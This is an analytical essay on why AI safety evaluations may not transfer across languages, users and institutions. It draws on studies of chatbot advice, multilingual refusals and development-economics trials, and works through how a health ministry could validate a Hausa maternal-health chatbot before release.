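Even a correct answer in the user's own language can be unsafe for that user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48 general questions about health and money. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, depending on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile. On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means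 "somewhat unsafe".

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The answers are the same across each row, and only the judge's knowledge of the user changes. One profile describes Aisha, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. Asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, the model recommended eating a bit less and weighing yourself once or twice a week. This is reasonable for most people who ask but could cause Aisha to relapse. The model advised people with "a history of disordered eating" to check with a professional, but only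 at the end of its answer.

The researchers' financial example is less convincing. James, a delivery driver with two children, has $3,500 of credit-card debt and no savings, and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer suggested keeping the money in a savings account while he decides, then paying off his credit cards. Kempermann and colleagues object that he would earn about 4% on the savings while paying more than 20% on his debt. But if the inheritance covers the debt, a month's delay would cost him only about $47.

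The size of the drop for vulnerable users is also uncertain. The instructions allowed o3 to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, so up to half of the roughly two-point drop could come from the instructions themselves. No doctors or financial advisers checked the ratings. Kempermann and colleagues see the similar results across models and topics as some evidence that o3 is reliable, but a biased judge given the same instructions would also produce similar results.

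Real users often share details about themselves, so the researchers repeated the test with one, three or five facts from the profile added to the question. They tried both the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same and produced nearly the same results.

Adding five facts narrowed the gap for highly vulnerable users but did not close it. In finance, the difference between ratings with and without the profile fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. In health, it fell from 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining gap in finance is smaller than the one point o3 could take off, so the added facts may have removed nearly all of the real difference. In health, some of the real difference would remain even after allowing for that point.

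This test probably overstates how much users reveal, because it relies on what people said they would mention. For example, a girl recovering from anorexia who wants to lose weight has a reason to leave out her illness.

### What users leave out

In a randomized study, Bean and colleagues (2025) tested language models on medical scenarios, both alone and when used by members of the public. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy was about 95% when the models worked directly from the written scenarios and about 35% when laypeople had to communicate the details.

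A simple formula shows where the rest could go:

*share of users who end up with the right answer = share who describe the problem well enough × model's accuracy given a good description × share who recognize the right answer in the reply*

If the model is still 95% accurate when it gets a good description, the two human steps together must succeed only about 37% of the time, as they would if each succeeded about 61% of the time. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop largely to users giving incomplete or misleading information. The overall figures alone aren't enough to determine how much was lost at each step.

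Their own study, which Google ran, tested a way to improve the descriptions. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five chatbot designs. One design let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four interviewed the user. The researchers counted a result as correct if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a clinician. The interview designs were correct in 72% to 78% of cases, and their accuracy averaged about 28% higher than the user-guided design's. Accuracy was similar in a separate US panel of 1,509 people, at 73% compared with 78% among the Fitbit users, so it carried over to a broader group in one country.

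However, only 1,228 of the Fitbit users reported a clinician's diagnosis, so the accuracy figures leave out people who never saw a clinician. The study also measured only whether the chatbot listed the right illness, not whether users recognized it or acted on it.

Users also need to know how soon to seek care, not only what illness they may have. *CARE-Bench* cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. The cases were written scenarios, so developers could have found this problem without recruiting patients, but only if they tested the urgency of the advice as well as the diagnosis.

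### Why simulated users may miss the problem

Recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. In a medical test, they give the model a patient's scenario and have it chat with the system being tested. But because the model has the whole scenario, it may describe every relevant detail clearly, which many real patients fail to do.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people, and simulated pupils and searchers seemed to know too much. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on a standard set of 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little of real users' frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with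 people. The tasks were not medical, but withholding or muddling information could matter at least as much in medicine.

Simulated users are also too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models play psychiatric patients and fill in symptom questionnaires. Their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real respondents with the same total score, and on most questionnaires the models reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

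This is a serious problem for safety tests because the people most at risk are often unusual. Suppose a chatbot's advice is dangerous for anyone more than two standard deviations above the average on some symptom. If the symptom follows a bell curve, that is about 23 in 1,000 real people. If simulated patients have the same average but half the spread, the same point is four standard deviations above the average, and only about 3 in 100,000 of them are beyond it. A test with 1,000 simulated patients would probably include no one in the dangerous range.

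Using larger models did not solve this. Giving the simulator a real person's symptom profile to put into words helped, restoring half to two-thirds of the variation in interviews. But that requires data from real patients, and profiles from Boston may not represent patients in Kano.

### Which gaps a stronger model closes

Stronger models seem to close much of the language gap, at least in larger African languages. In Akinode and colleagues' tests, the gap in refusals narrowed sharply over successive GPT models, and the frontier model's four Hausa answers suggest something similar for medical advice. But the United Nations panel cites recent studies that found the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing. Both could be true if the best models are improving in Hausa and Swahili while cheaper models and smaller languages lag behind. A clinic without a reliable connection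 gets little benefit from a frontier model that runs only online.

More medical knowledge helps much less when the user has not explained the problem. In the formula above, raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% would increase the share of users who get the right answer from 35% to 36%. Raising the share who describe their problem well enough from 61% to 80% would increase it to 46%. A stronger model might get better descriptions by asking better questions, but Breda and colleagues got their improvement by changing the interview instructions.

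The three models in Kempermann and colleagues' study scored almost the same for highly vulnerable users, from 2.8 to 3.2, and none of them had information about who was asking. Many chatbots can now store earlier conversations, which could supply some of that information. But if a family shares one phone, the chatbot may mix up several people's histories.

None of these studies tested both problems together. The Hausa study had no patients, and Breda and colleagues recruited theirs from Fitbit users and a US panel. A model that correctly answers carefully written Hausa questions may still give bad advice when a worried father types one line of mixed Hausa and English without mentioning that his child has stopped drinking.

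## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The worried father's message combines two problems, and most of the seven cases also involve several changes at once.

| Case | What the first tests showed | What changed | What broke | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders for HIV treatment | Weekly texts raised adherence in two Kenyan trials | Country, patients, counselling, follow-up calls | No gain in India or Kampala | A gain in a small trial in rural Uganda |
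| Fingerprint checks on welfare | Less theft and no sign of exclusion in Andhra Pradesh | Benefit, type of fraud, fallback, government's aims | In Jharkhand, the check alone did not reduce theft, and some households lost food | Few people lost rations in Krishna district, where officials could override the machine |
| Eye screening | Accurate grades on stored Thai photographs | Poor light, slow connections, waiting patients | The system rejected over a fifth of photographs | Accuracy on clear photographs |
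| AI Consult | Fewer errors in clinicians' notes | The outcome, from notes to patients' recovery | No clear benefit for patients | Better notes |
| Refusals | Models refused most harmful requests in English | Language, local content | Cheaper models gave more harmful answers | The best models' refusals |
| Safety filters | Good detection of listed harms in English | Language, local rules | More errors, and harms missing from the list | Detection of known harms in some new languages |
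| Medical and financial advice | Good answers to clear questions in English | Hausa, vulnerable users, incomplete descriptions | Wrong or unsuitable advice | An interviewing chatbot's accuracy in a second US group |

### Four reasons for failure

Sometimes the new setting has more of the inputs that a system handles badly. Refusals, filters and medical advice all got worse when people wrote in languages the models handled less well, and the eye-screening system received blurred photographs of a kind that its first test had left out. The transport formula can correct for a different mix of inputs, but only if the testers measured performance on those inputs separately.

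A safeguard can also depend on something the new place lacks. Jharkhand had little identity fraud for fingerprint checks to stop, and no backup as simple as Andhra Pradesh's paper list. The text reminders may be another example, since few patients in the Indian trial missed enough doses for a reminder to help. The Kampala result needs a different explanation.

AI Consult is the clearest case of a proxy that did not track the outcome, because it improved the notes without a clear benefit to patients. This happened within the same network of clinics, so an evaluation result can fail to predict outcomes even when the system stays in the same setting. Refusal counts are also an unreliable proxy, as the off-target answers in Amharic showed.

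Finally, the test may not cover the harm at all. A filter with a fixed list of harms can miss false reassurance to a young Nigerian smoker, even if it handles the language well. In the Thai clinics, the accuracy figures did not count unnecessary trips after a rejected photograph. The advice that could have caused Aisha's relapse would pass a test that scored answers for a generic user.

### Where safety carried over

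Google's model graded clear photographs accurately in Thailand, India and remote Australia. Bleeding in the retina looks much the same from place to place, so the correct grade does not depend on location. But this consistency did not prevent the commercial system from doing badly on handheld pictures. Google's developers had trained their model on a larger and more varied set of photographs than hospital pictures of dilated eyes, and had made it reject any photograph it could not grade.

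The CREST filter worked in languages outside its safety training, probably because its underlying model had already been trained on a lot of text in them. In Krishna district, success probably depended on village officials being able to override the machine.

In these examples, the safeguard had what it needed in the new setting, whether that was training data or an official with the authority to override it. However, most of the successes are limited to grades, refusals and labels, and only the Krishna survey recorded whether people said they had lost anything.

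### How well one evaluation predicts another

Seven cases are too few to show how often results transfer. Development economists have more evidence on this question, because researchers have evaluated some kinds of programme dozens of times. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, from bed nets to microcredit. For the median pairing of a programme with an outcome, predictions based on the other studies were right 67% of the time about whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect, compared with 50% for guessing. Collins, in *Generalisability*, reports 61%, from the version of Vivalt's paper published in 2020.

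A simplified form of Vivalt's model shows where such percentages come from. If the true effects in different places follow a bell curve, then:

*chance that the effect in a new place has the same sign as the average = Φ(|μ| / τ)*

If a guardrail's effects across places follow a bell curve, the chance that it reduces harm in a given place is Φ(μ/τ). Here μ is the average reduction in harm, τ is the standard deviation between places, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Suppose a guardrail prevents 10 harms per 1,000 users on average, with a standard deviation of 20 between places. The chance that it reduces harm in a given place is then Φ(0.5), or 69%, so it would increase harm in nearly a third of places.

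These percentages may make the problem look worse than it is, because getting the sign wrong matters little if the effect is close to zero. Some results were also much more predictable, with at least a 90% chance of getting the sign right for the effects of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and text reminders on attendance. Even so, weekly texts did not keep more patients in care in the later Nairobi trial.

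Many good trials can still mislead if the places that volunteer first are unusual. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines 111 randomized trials in which US utilities tested letters from the company Opower on 8.6 million households. The letters give tips on saving electricity and compare each household's use with its neighbours'. They cut use by about 1.7% in the first ten trials, but by an average of only 1.26% in the next 101.

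Allcott had detailed data on 508,000 households from the first ten trials, so he could reweight them to resemble the households at the later sites, much as the transport formula requires. The resulting forecast of savings was still a third too high. A second method, which adjusted for features such as electric heating, gave a forecast that was 50% too high. Its forecasts for individual sites showed no correlation with the actual savings.

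The household data did not capture everything that set the early sites apart. Utilities in richer, more environmentalist areas tended to join first, and many began with heavy users, who respond more to the letters. Penda's clinics may be unusual in a similar way.

This kind of selection can also hide danger. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons whose patients had rarely died. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues then found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have been better off with drugs.

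### When weaker local evidence is better

A government often has to choose between a careful trial from another country and a less reliable study of its own population. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, compared the expected squared errors of the two:

*local study = sampling error + bias²*

*foreign trial = sampling error + variance of the true effect between places*

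Class size is one example. In a US trial, the effect of larger classes on test scores was −0.27 standard deviations. In an Indian trial it was +0.064, and a simple comparison of Indian pupils that ignored the randomization gave +0.027. Relying on the simple comparison would give an error of 0.037, while applying the US result to India would give an error of 0.334, about nine times as large.

Pritchett and Sandefur found the same pattern in four other bodies of research, but they call the exercise illustrative because they had so few estimates. In a later paper, *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (2015), they report that the advantage of local evidence shrinks as researchers repeat the trials elsewhere, though it may not disappear.

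Allcott found the opposite for the Opower letters, where trials from other sites predicted a site's savings better than a non-randomized study of the site itself. The two findings are compatible because savings varied fairly little between sites, while the non-randomized estimates were badly biased. Pritchett (2023) calls the choice between the two kinds of evidence an "empirically contingent question".

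The same reasoning applies to language models. On standard requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers 2% of the time in English and 58% of the time in Yoruba. Even a Yoruba test with a judge that was off by 20 points would have given a much better estimate of the Yoruba rate than the English result did. For GPT-5.6 Luna, whose safety score was only 2 points lower in African languages than in English, the English score would have been a better estimate than a test with such a judge. But nobody could have known that the gap was small without a decent test in those languages.

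### The same contract under two employers

In most of the seven cases, the institution changed together with the users or the technology, so the effect of the institution alone is unclear. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned which institution carried out a reform. The reform, which had improved learning in earlier trials, gave schools an extra teacher on a short contract. Of 192 state primary schools across all eight Kenyan provinces, 64 were to get a teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 were to get one through the government on the same terms, and 64 were to get no extra teacher.

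In a sample drawn from every province, test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations when the charity was the employer, but there was no detectable gain when the government was.

Short contracts are supposed to motivate teachers because good teachers can expect renewal. During the trial, however, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government group were less likely than the charity's to believe that their contracts depended on performance. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that they were also paid three months late, compared with two for the charity's teachers, and were present in class 63% of the time, compared with 73%. These explanations are tentative because the researchers did not randomize teachers' beliefs or pay delays.

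The government could have succeeded. In the schools where it hired centrally, paid more and trained parents' committees to oversee the teacher, scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations. That figure is very uncertain because the trial assigned only four schools to this combination. The national programme did not adopt the features that had worked best. Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics. An AI safeguard that relies on staff to read alerts or review answers could similarly lose its effect when a ministry takes over from a well-funded pilot.

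### Whether better models will be enough

Some people think the whole problem comes from weak models and will disappear as models improve. They have good evidence for this when it comes to language, since the best recent models refuse harmful requests in several African languages almost as reliably as in English.

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 207 studies of safety and finds that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. If developers measure safety mainly in English, they will mainly notice progress in English and may overestimate how far it extends, which is a strong reason to test in more languages.

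The paper's claim that larger models won't help is less convincing. In support, it cites reward models, which score answers during safety training and pick the better answer only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. Yet the newest models improved greatly in several African languages, perhaps because safety training in English carried over. Much of the paper's evidence on harmful answers also comes from a 2024 study of GPT-4, including an example the paper attributes to GPT-5.

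Lucas and colleagues' own experiment suggests that how well a safety filter works across dialects depends heavily on its training data. They tested 20 filters of widely varying size on 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, the filters averaged 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Training on the dialects nearly eliminated the gap and raised accuracy to 97.4%, although the rate of missed harms remained about 6 points higher for speakers of six dialects.

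Developers can't yet rely on a general technique to make up for lacking the right data. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), several studies found that no training method designed to help models transfer to new settings consistently beats ordinary training on the standard benchmarks.

Better models help much less when the failure is outside the model. Even a perfect eye-screening model would not help patients who never reach a specialist. Clinicians seldom followed AI Consult's red alerts in full, although most of the advice was sound. In Jharkhand, perfect fingerprint matching would not have stopped dealers from giving real customers too little grain.

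A more capable model could make up for some of these gaps. It might ask the father whether his child is still drinking and whether they can reach a clinic tonight. It could also help people list local harms, as GPT-5 did when it turned African experts' questions into rules. But if no clinic is within reach, the model can't make its usual advice to see a doctor any safer.

### Whether every place is unique

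The Opower trials are strong evidence against the view that nothing generalizes because every context is unique. The letters reduced electricity use at all 111 sites, by between 0.5% and 2.6%. Results from the early trials were a poor guide to the size of the effect at later sites, but a very reliable one to its direction. The average saving was about three times the standard deviation between sites, so the formula above gives a chance of more than 99% that the letters would also save energy at another site like these.

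Differences between places can also be partly noise. In six randomized trials of microcredit, estimated effects on yearly household spending ranged from a $700 fall in Bosnia to a $600 rise in Mongolia, according to Center for Global Development's *Six newly published RCTs show limited impacts on poverty* (2015). But VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* attributes about 60% of the variation in microcredit results to sampling error, so local culture could not explain most of it. The programmes also differed, with interest rates from 15% in Morocco to 110% in Mexico, so some of the remaining variation may arise because different products were all called microcredit.

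Sampling error accounts for much less of the variation in Vivalt's larger collection, about 9%, so most of the differences there are real. The studies' characteristics explain part of these differences. For cash payments and school enrolment, the single most useful characteristic reduced the variance between studies by about a fifth. For deworming and children's weight, the reduction was about two-thirds, but this is probably too optimistic because there were only nine studies and the characteristic was chosen for fitting best. The four reasons for failure need similar caution because they come from cases whose results were already known.

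Even local testing relies on results generalizing to some extent. A test at one clinic in Kano in March is useful only if it helps predict what will happen at a nearby clinic, or at the same clinic in April.

### What the comparison can't settle

Most of the development studies measured benefits, so Vivalt's 67% reflects how well studies predict gains in income, health or schooling. Rare harms could be easier or harder to predict. There seems to be no comparable collection of safety evaluations repeated across many places.

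Selective publication makes transfer look worse than it is. Collins describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that encourage people to take up a service. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two US nudge units. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference. When the first published result is inflated, a later trial that finds the smaller true effect can look like a failure of transfer. This may be part of what happened with the Kenyan text messages.

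Other results go unrecorded. *From pilot to policy* (2026), an opinion article, describes AI tools for detecting tuberculosis in Kenya and Rwanda that did well until donor funding ended and hospitals struggled to pay for subscriptions and data storage. When a project stops for lack of money, nobody learns whether it would have stayed safe. Filters that work in a new country may also attract less research than filters that fail.

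The development cases are also an imperfect guide to AI because a company can update an online model for everyone at once. Better refusals in Hausa would reach users in Kano and Niamey on the same day, while Kenya had to change its schools one by one. A new fault would spread just as fast, and a clinic's test from March might not apply to the model it uses in April. A clinic that runs a downloaded model keeps the version it tested, including its faults. Either way, the people around the model change more slowly. Penda could fix AI Consult's slow answers by rewriting the software, but experienced colleagues still had to coach the clinicians.

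## What validating a safeguard in its own setting would require

Suppose a company has tested a maternal-health chatbot in English at clinics in Nairobi, and a health ministry in northern Nigeria now wants to offer it to Hausa speakers. When a woman describes an emergency, the chatbot tells her to go to hospital and alerts a nurse, who phones her. The chatbot and its results are invented, but the steps for testing it address problems from the seven cases.

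### A claim that someone can check

"The chatbot is safe in emergencies" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that when an adult woman in Nairobi writes in English about a danger sign, such as heavy bleeding or a severe headache with blurred vision, this version of the chatbot sends her to hospital more than 99% of the time. Because this claim states its context, it clearly doesn't cover a woman in Kano who writes in Hausa.

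The ministry then lists the assumptions behind the claim: the woman can read, has a phone to herself and knows that her headache is worth mentioning, her message gets through, the nurse speaks her language, and a hospital within reach will treat her. The ministry can find more by going through the four reasons for failure in the previous section. It can and should check some of these assumptions by phoning the hospitals, which would take an afternoon. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization (WHO) considers necessary.

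Local people also need to extend the list of harms. The company's list might cover missed emergencies and wrong doses. A midwife in Kano might add the custom of bathing in very hot water after a birth, which can scald the mother, or a husband who reads the messages on a shared phone. Ireri and colleagues suggest that AI specialists estimate what a model can do and local health or security experts estimate what would follow from it. The ministry could ask several groups separately and count how many new harms each one adds. If the fifth group is still adding harms, the list is unfinished. If it adds none, the list may still have gaps, but probably fewer.

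### Testing in Hausa before anyone relies on it

Midwives and mothers should write the test messages in Hausa from scratch, much as RabakBench started from Singlish comments. The messages should include the spelling mistakes, abbreviations and bits of English that people use. Some should describe harmless complaints, because otherwise a chatbot that tells everyone to go to hospital would get a perfect score.

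If another model judges the answers, native speakers have to check its judgments. In the joint tests of AI agents by national institutes, automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Overall agreement with native speakers is a poor measure of a judge. If 10 of 300 answers are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with the native speakers 97% of the time. Testers should instead measure the share of unsafe answers that the judge identifies. They need plenty of unsafe answers to do this, and can write some for the test.

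The chatbot can then run silently beside existing care. For a few weeks it receives the questions that women text to the ministry's nurse line, but only reviewers see its answers, and the nurses reply as usual. The run shows the real mix of questions, which is an input to the transport formula, and how well the chatbot works over the network at busy hours. The reviewers must be able to warn a nurse if the chatbot flags an emergency that she missed. A silent run can't show whether women would follow the chatbot's advice, and it leaves out women who would never text a nurse.

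Before release, the ministry should also make the safeguard fail on purpose. Suppose the fallback for a missed alert is a nurse who reads through recent conversations every two hours. Engineers switch off the alerts, and staff posing as patients send 60 emergencies. The nurses find and phone 40 of the 45 who write during the day, but only 3 of the 15 who write at night. Reporting only the overall rate of 72% would conceal the night-time rate of 20%. The ministry could hire a night nurse, or have the chatbot give every user the number of a hospital that is open all night. Ireri and colleagues favour designs that stay safe when no human is watching, because power cuts and poor connections can prevent people from stepping in. Where people are available, they need the authority to act, like the village officials in Andhra Pradesh who could override a failed fingerprint check.

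### Release in stages

The ministry could start with 20 clinics and randomly choose ten to get the chatbot first, while the other ten keep only the nurse line. It would then compare the share of women with a danger sign who reached a hospital within a day. By the formula used for the Penda trial, detecting a drop from 60% to 50% takes about 385 women with a danger sign in each group. If one woman in ten has such a sign during the study, the ministry has to follow 3,850 women in each group, plus more to allow, as the Penda trial did, for similar results among women at the same clinic. A trial of this size would still be far too small to detect a rise in deaths, so someone independent should also review every death and near-death as it happens.

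The ministry must keep track of the women who stop using the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 women register and 600 are still using it after a month. Six of those 600, or 1%, had an emergency and got no care. Health workers then contact a random 50 of the 400 who stopped, and find that five had an emergency and got no care. This suggests about 40 such women among those who stopped, although with a sample of 50 the number could be less than half or more than twice that. A report on active users alone would have missed most of the harm. The ministry also needs the same figures from the comparison clinics, because the chatbot did not necessarily cause the harm.

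Before release, the ministry and the company should agree in writing on which changes require a new test. These include a new version of the model, a new language or region, a change in treatment guidelines, and shorter hours for the nurses. If they wait until a new test would delay a launch, the company will be reluctant to call a change important.

### How many tests are enough

If the true rate of unsafe answers is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

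*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the ministry can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but after 30 it can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 10%.

This applies to each group separately. Suppose the ministry wants the assurance for five kinds of emergency, in three ways of writing (standard Hausa, Hausa mixed with English, and very short messages), during pregnancy and after birth. That makes thirty groups, which together require 9,000 clean tests.

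The tests must also be independent. If the 300 messages are really 60 questions in five wordings each, the chatbot will tend to get all five right or all five wrong. The effective number of tests is:

*n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here *m* is the number of wordings and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, 300 messages provide as much information as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 3%. A judge that misses unsafe answers also raises the bound. If it recognizes 80% of them, 300 independent tests with no detected failures give an upper bound of 1.25%.

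If the ministry demanded a perfect record, it would also reject good tools. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 emergencies has a 74% chance of passing all of 300 tests, but only about one chance in 8,000 of passing all 9,000. The ministry can allow a few failures if it runs more tests. One failure in 474 tests, or two in 630, also gives an upper bound of 1%. With 630 tests and two failures allowed, this chatbot would pass in any one group about 97% of the time. The ministry has to choose the rule before it sees the results, since otherwise it could keep testing until the chatbot passed.

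### Borrowing evidence from similar groups

Nobody needs to treat thirty groups as if they had nothing in common. If the chatbot handles heavy bleeding well in standard Hausa, it probably does fairly well when the message contains some English. In a simple version of pooling, a clean test in a similar group counts as a fraction *a* of a clean test in this one:

*upper bound ≈ 3 / (n + a × N)*

Here *n* is the number of clean tests in the group, and *N* is the number in all the similar groups.

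| Value of *a* | Assumption | Clean tests per group | Total for thirty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Other groups tell us nothing | 300 | 9,000 |
| 0.07 | Other groups tell us a little | 100 | 3,000 |
| 1 | All groups have the same rate | 10 | 300 |

Even a small *a* cuts the testing by two-thirds, because each group's estimate can also use results from the 29 others. But *a* is hard to choose when no group has any failures, because you can't tell from the results how much the groups differ. It then has to be based on earlier tests or on judgement. With *a* = 1, one group could have a failure rate of 30% while the other 29 had none, and the average would still be 1%. Ten tests would find no failures in that group about 3% of the time, and would usually find none in a group with a 5% failure rate.

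Setting a minimum number of tests for each group limits this risk. If a group's true failure rate is 3%, 100 tests will reveal at least one failure 95% of the time. So 3,000 tests, with at least 100 in each group, may be a reasonable compromise for the chatbot. For groups that local experts expect to be unusual, such as very short messages about convulsions, the ministry should probably run the full 300 tests.

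### How tuberculosis programmes set a threshold

Health programmes already do something like this for software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The software scores each X-ray, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and people who score above a threshold get a laboratory test of their sputum. In its updated screening guidelines, WHO began recommending such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, and WHO (2025) kept this as a conditional recommendation.

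WHO's April 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, explains how to choose the threshold. WHO developed it with TDR, a tropical disease research programme it hosts. A threshold that works in one place may not work in another, because people found through community screening are often less ill than those who come to a clinic, HIV makes tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray, and smoking or other lung disease can make the software less accurate.

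In the toolkit's main design, everyone in the study gets both an X-ray and a laboratory test, whatever the X-ray shows. This is expensive, but it is the only way to count the cases that the software misses. The programme then calculates, for every possible threshold, how many cases it would find, how many people would need a follow-up test, and what that would cost. The number of confirmed cases needed to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points is:

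*n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / 0.05²*

Validation requires 138 tuberculosis cases if sensitivity is 90% and 384 if it is 50%. Finding that many cases means screening 6,900 to 19,200 people where 2% have tuberculosis, but only 690 to 1,920 in a clinic where 20% of patients have it. A programme can also use 276 to 768 stored X-rays from people whose diagnosis is already known, but those people may not resemble the ones it will screen.

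In WHO's example, testing 1,600 participants takes four months at two sites that can each run ten tests a day. At the assumed price of $13 a test, testing would cost about $21,000. Several sites can share one study only if their populations and settings are the same. A city hospital, a screening programme for miners and a rural campaign may each need its own study.

Default thresholds can be poorly suited to the place where a tool is used. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda for tuberculosis. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the software found an estimated 79.1% of cases. At 0.1 it found 89.9%, but the share of people who needed a laboratory test rose from 5.4% to 16.9%. The researchers did not test people who scored below 0.1, and the detection estimates assume that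 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If the true share was 0.3%, the software found only 65.6% of cases at the 0.5 threshold and 74.5% at 0.1.

A single threshold can also perform differently from country to country. Among patients with a long-lasting cough in seven countries, the program CAD4TB found 80% of tuberculosis cases in Tanzania and 95.5% in the country where it did best, although chance could explain part of that gap. Local calibration can reveal such a problem without solving it, because a threshold low enough to find 90% of cases in Tanzania would also require laboratory tests for more than half of the patients there who don't have tuberculosis.

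Scores from different products aren't interchangeable either. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans. The median score for people with confirmed tuberculosis was 0.95 on one product and 0.45 on another. Most products were less accurate for older people, people with HIV and people who had previously had tuberculosis.

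The Ugandan results also show that pooling groups can hide differences in risk, though sometimes with little effect on how many cases are found. Sung and colleagues found that the score at which one person in 50 would test positive was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women of 40 and over, so a single threshold treats people with very different risks alike. But separate thresholds by age and sex raised the share of cases found only from 75.0% to 76.9%, with the same rate of false alarms. A programme there that is short of money could reasonably use one threshold for everyone.

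The tuberculosis programme is easier to validate than a chatbot's advice because it has one number to adjust and laboratory tests can confirm who was ill. No such test can show whether a chatbot's answer was safe for a woman who lives three hours from a hospital, so the ministry would have to rely on midwives' judgement and on following the women afterwards.

### Who would run the tests and pay for them

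Ireri and colleagues make the broadest case for testing in African conditions. They argue that African governments should write detailed safety requirements, in proportion to the risk, into their AI policies. They also want developers to include African conditions in their tests and give African researchers computing grants and access to models.

However, their paper is about catastrophes. They define a severe risk as one that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its annual output, and they exclude harm that builds up slowly. A chatbot that contributed to 1,000 deaths over ten years would fall outside this definition. The economic threshold still improves on those of the big developers, which start at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion is about 6% of Britain's annual output but 150% of Kenya's. For ordinary medical advice, though,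 a health ministry would need a much lower threshold than any of these.

They also conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose weaknesses a model has everywhere than to create new kinds of misalignment, meaning a model's failure to do what people intend. If that is right, a developer can learn something from a test in Hausa about its model in other places, which supports asking developers to pay.

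*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI safety institute and an early-warning system with test sets in more than 25 African languages. It reports concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the states measured. A shared institute makes sense because Hausa speakers live in several countries, and one good set of Hausa messages could serve them all. The institute could not do the local checks, such as whether the night nurse in a particular district answers her phone.

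An institute would also need lasting resources. The twelve African evaluation projects examined in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* all depended on temporary grants, free computing credits or similar support. None documented having all three of a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and its own computing power. Kenya's national institute has the first two, but the public record does not show that it has its own computing power.

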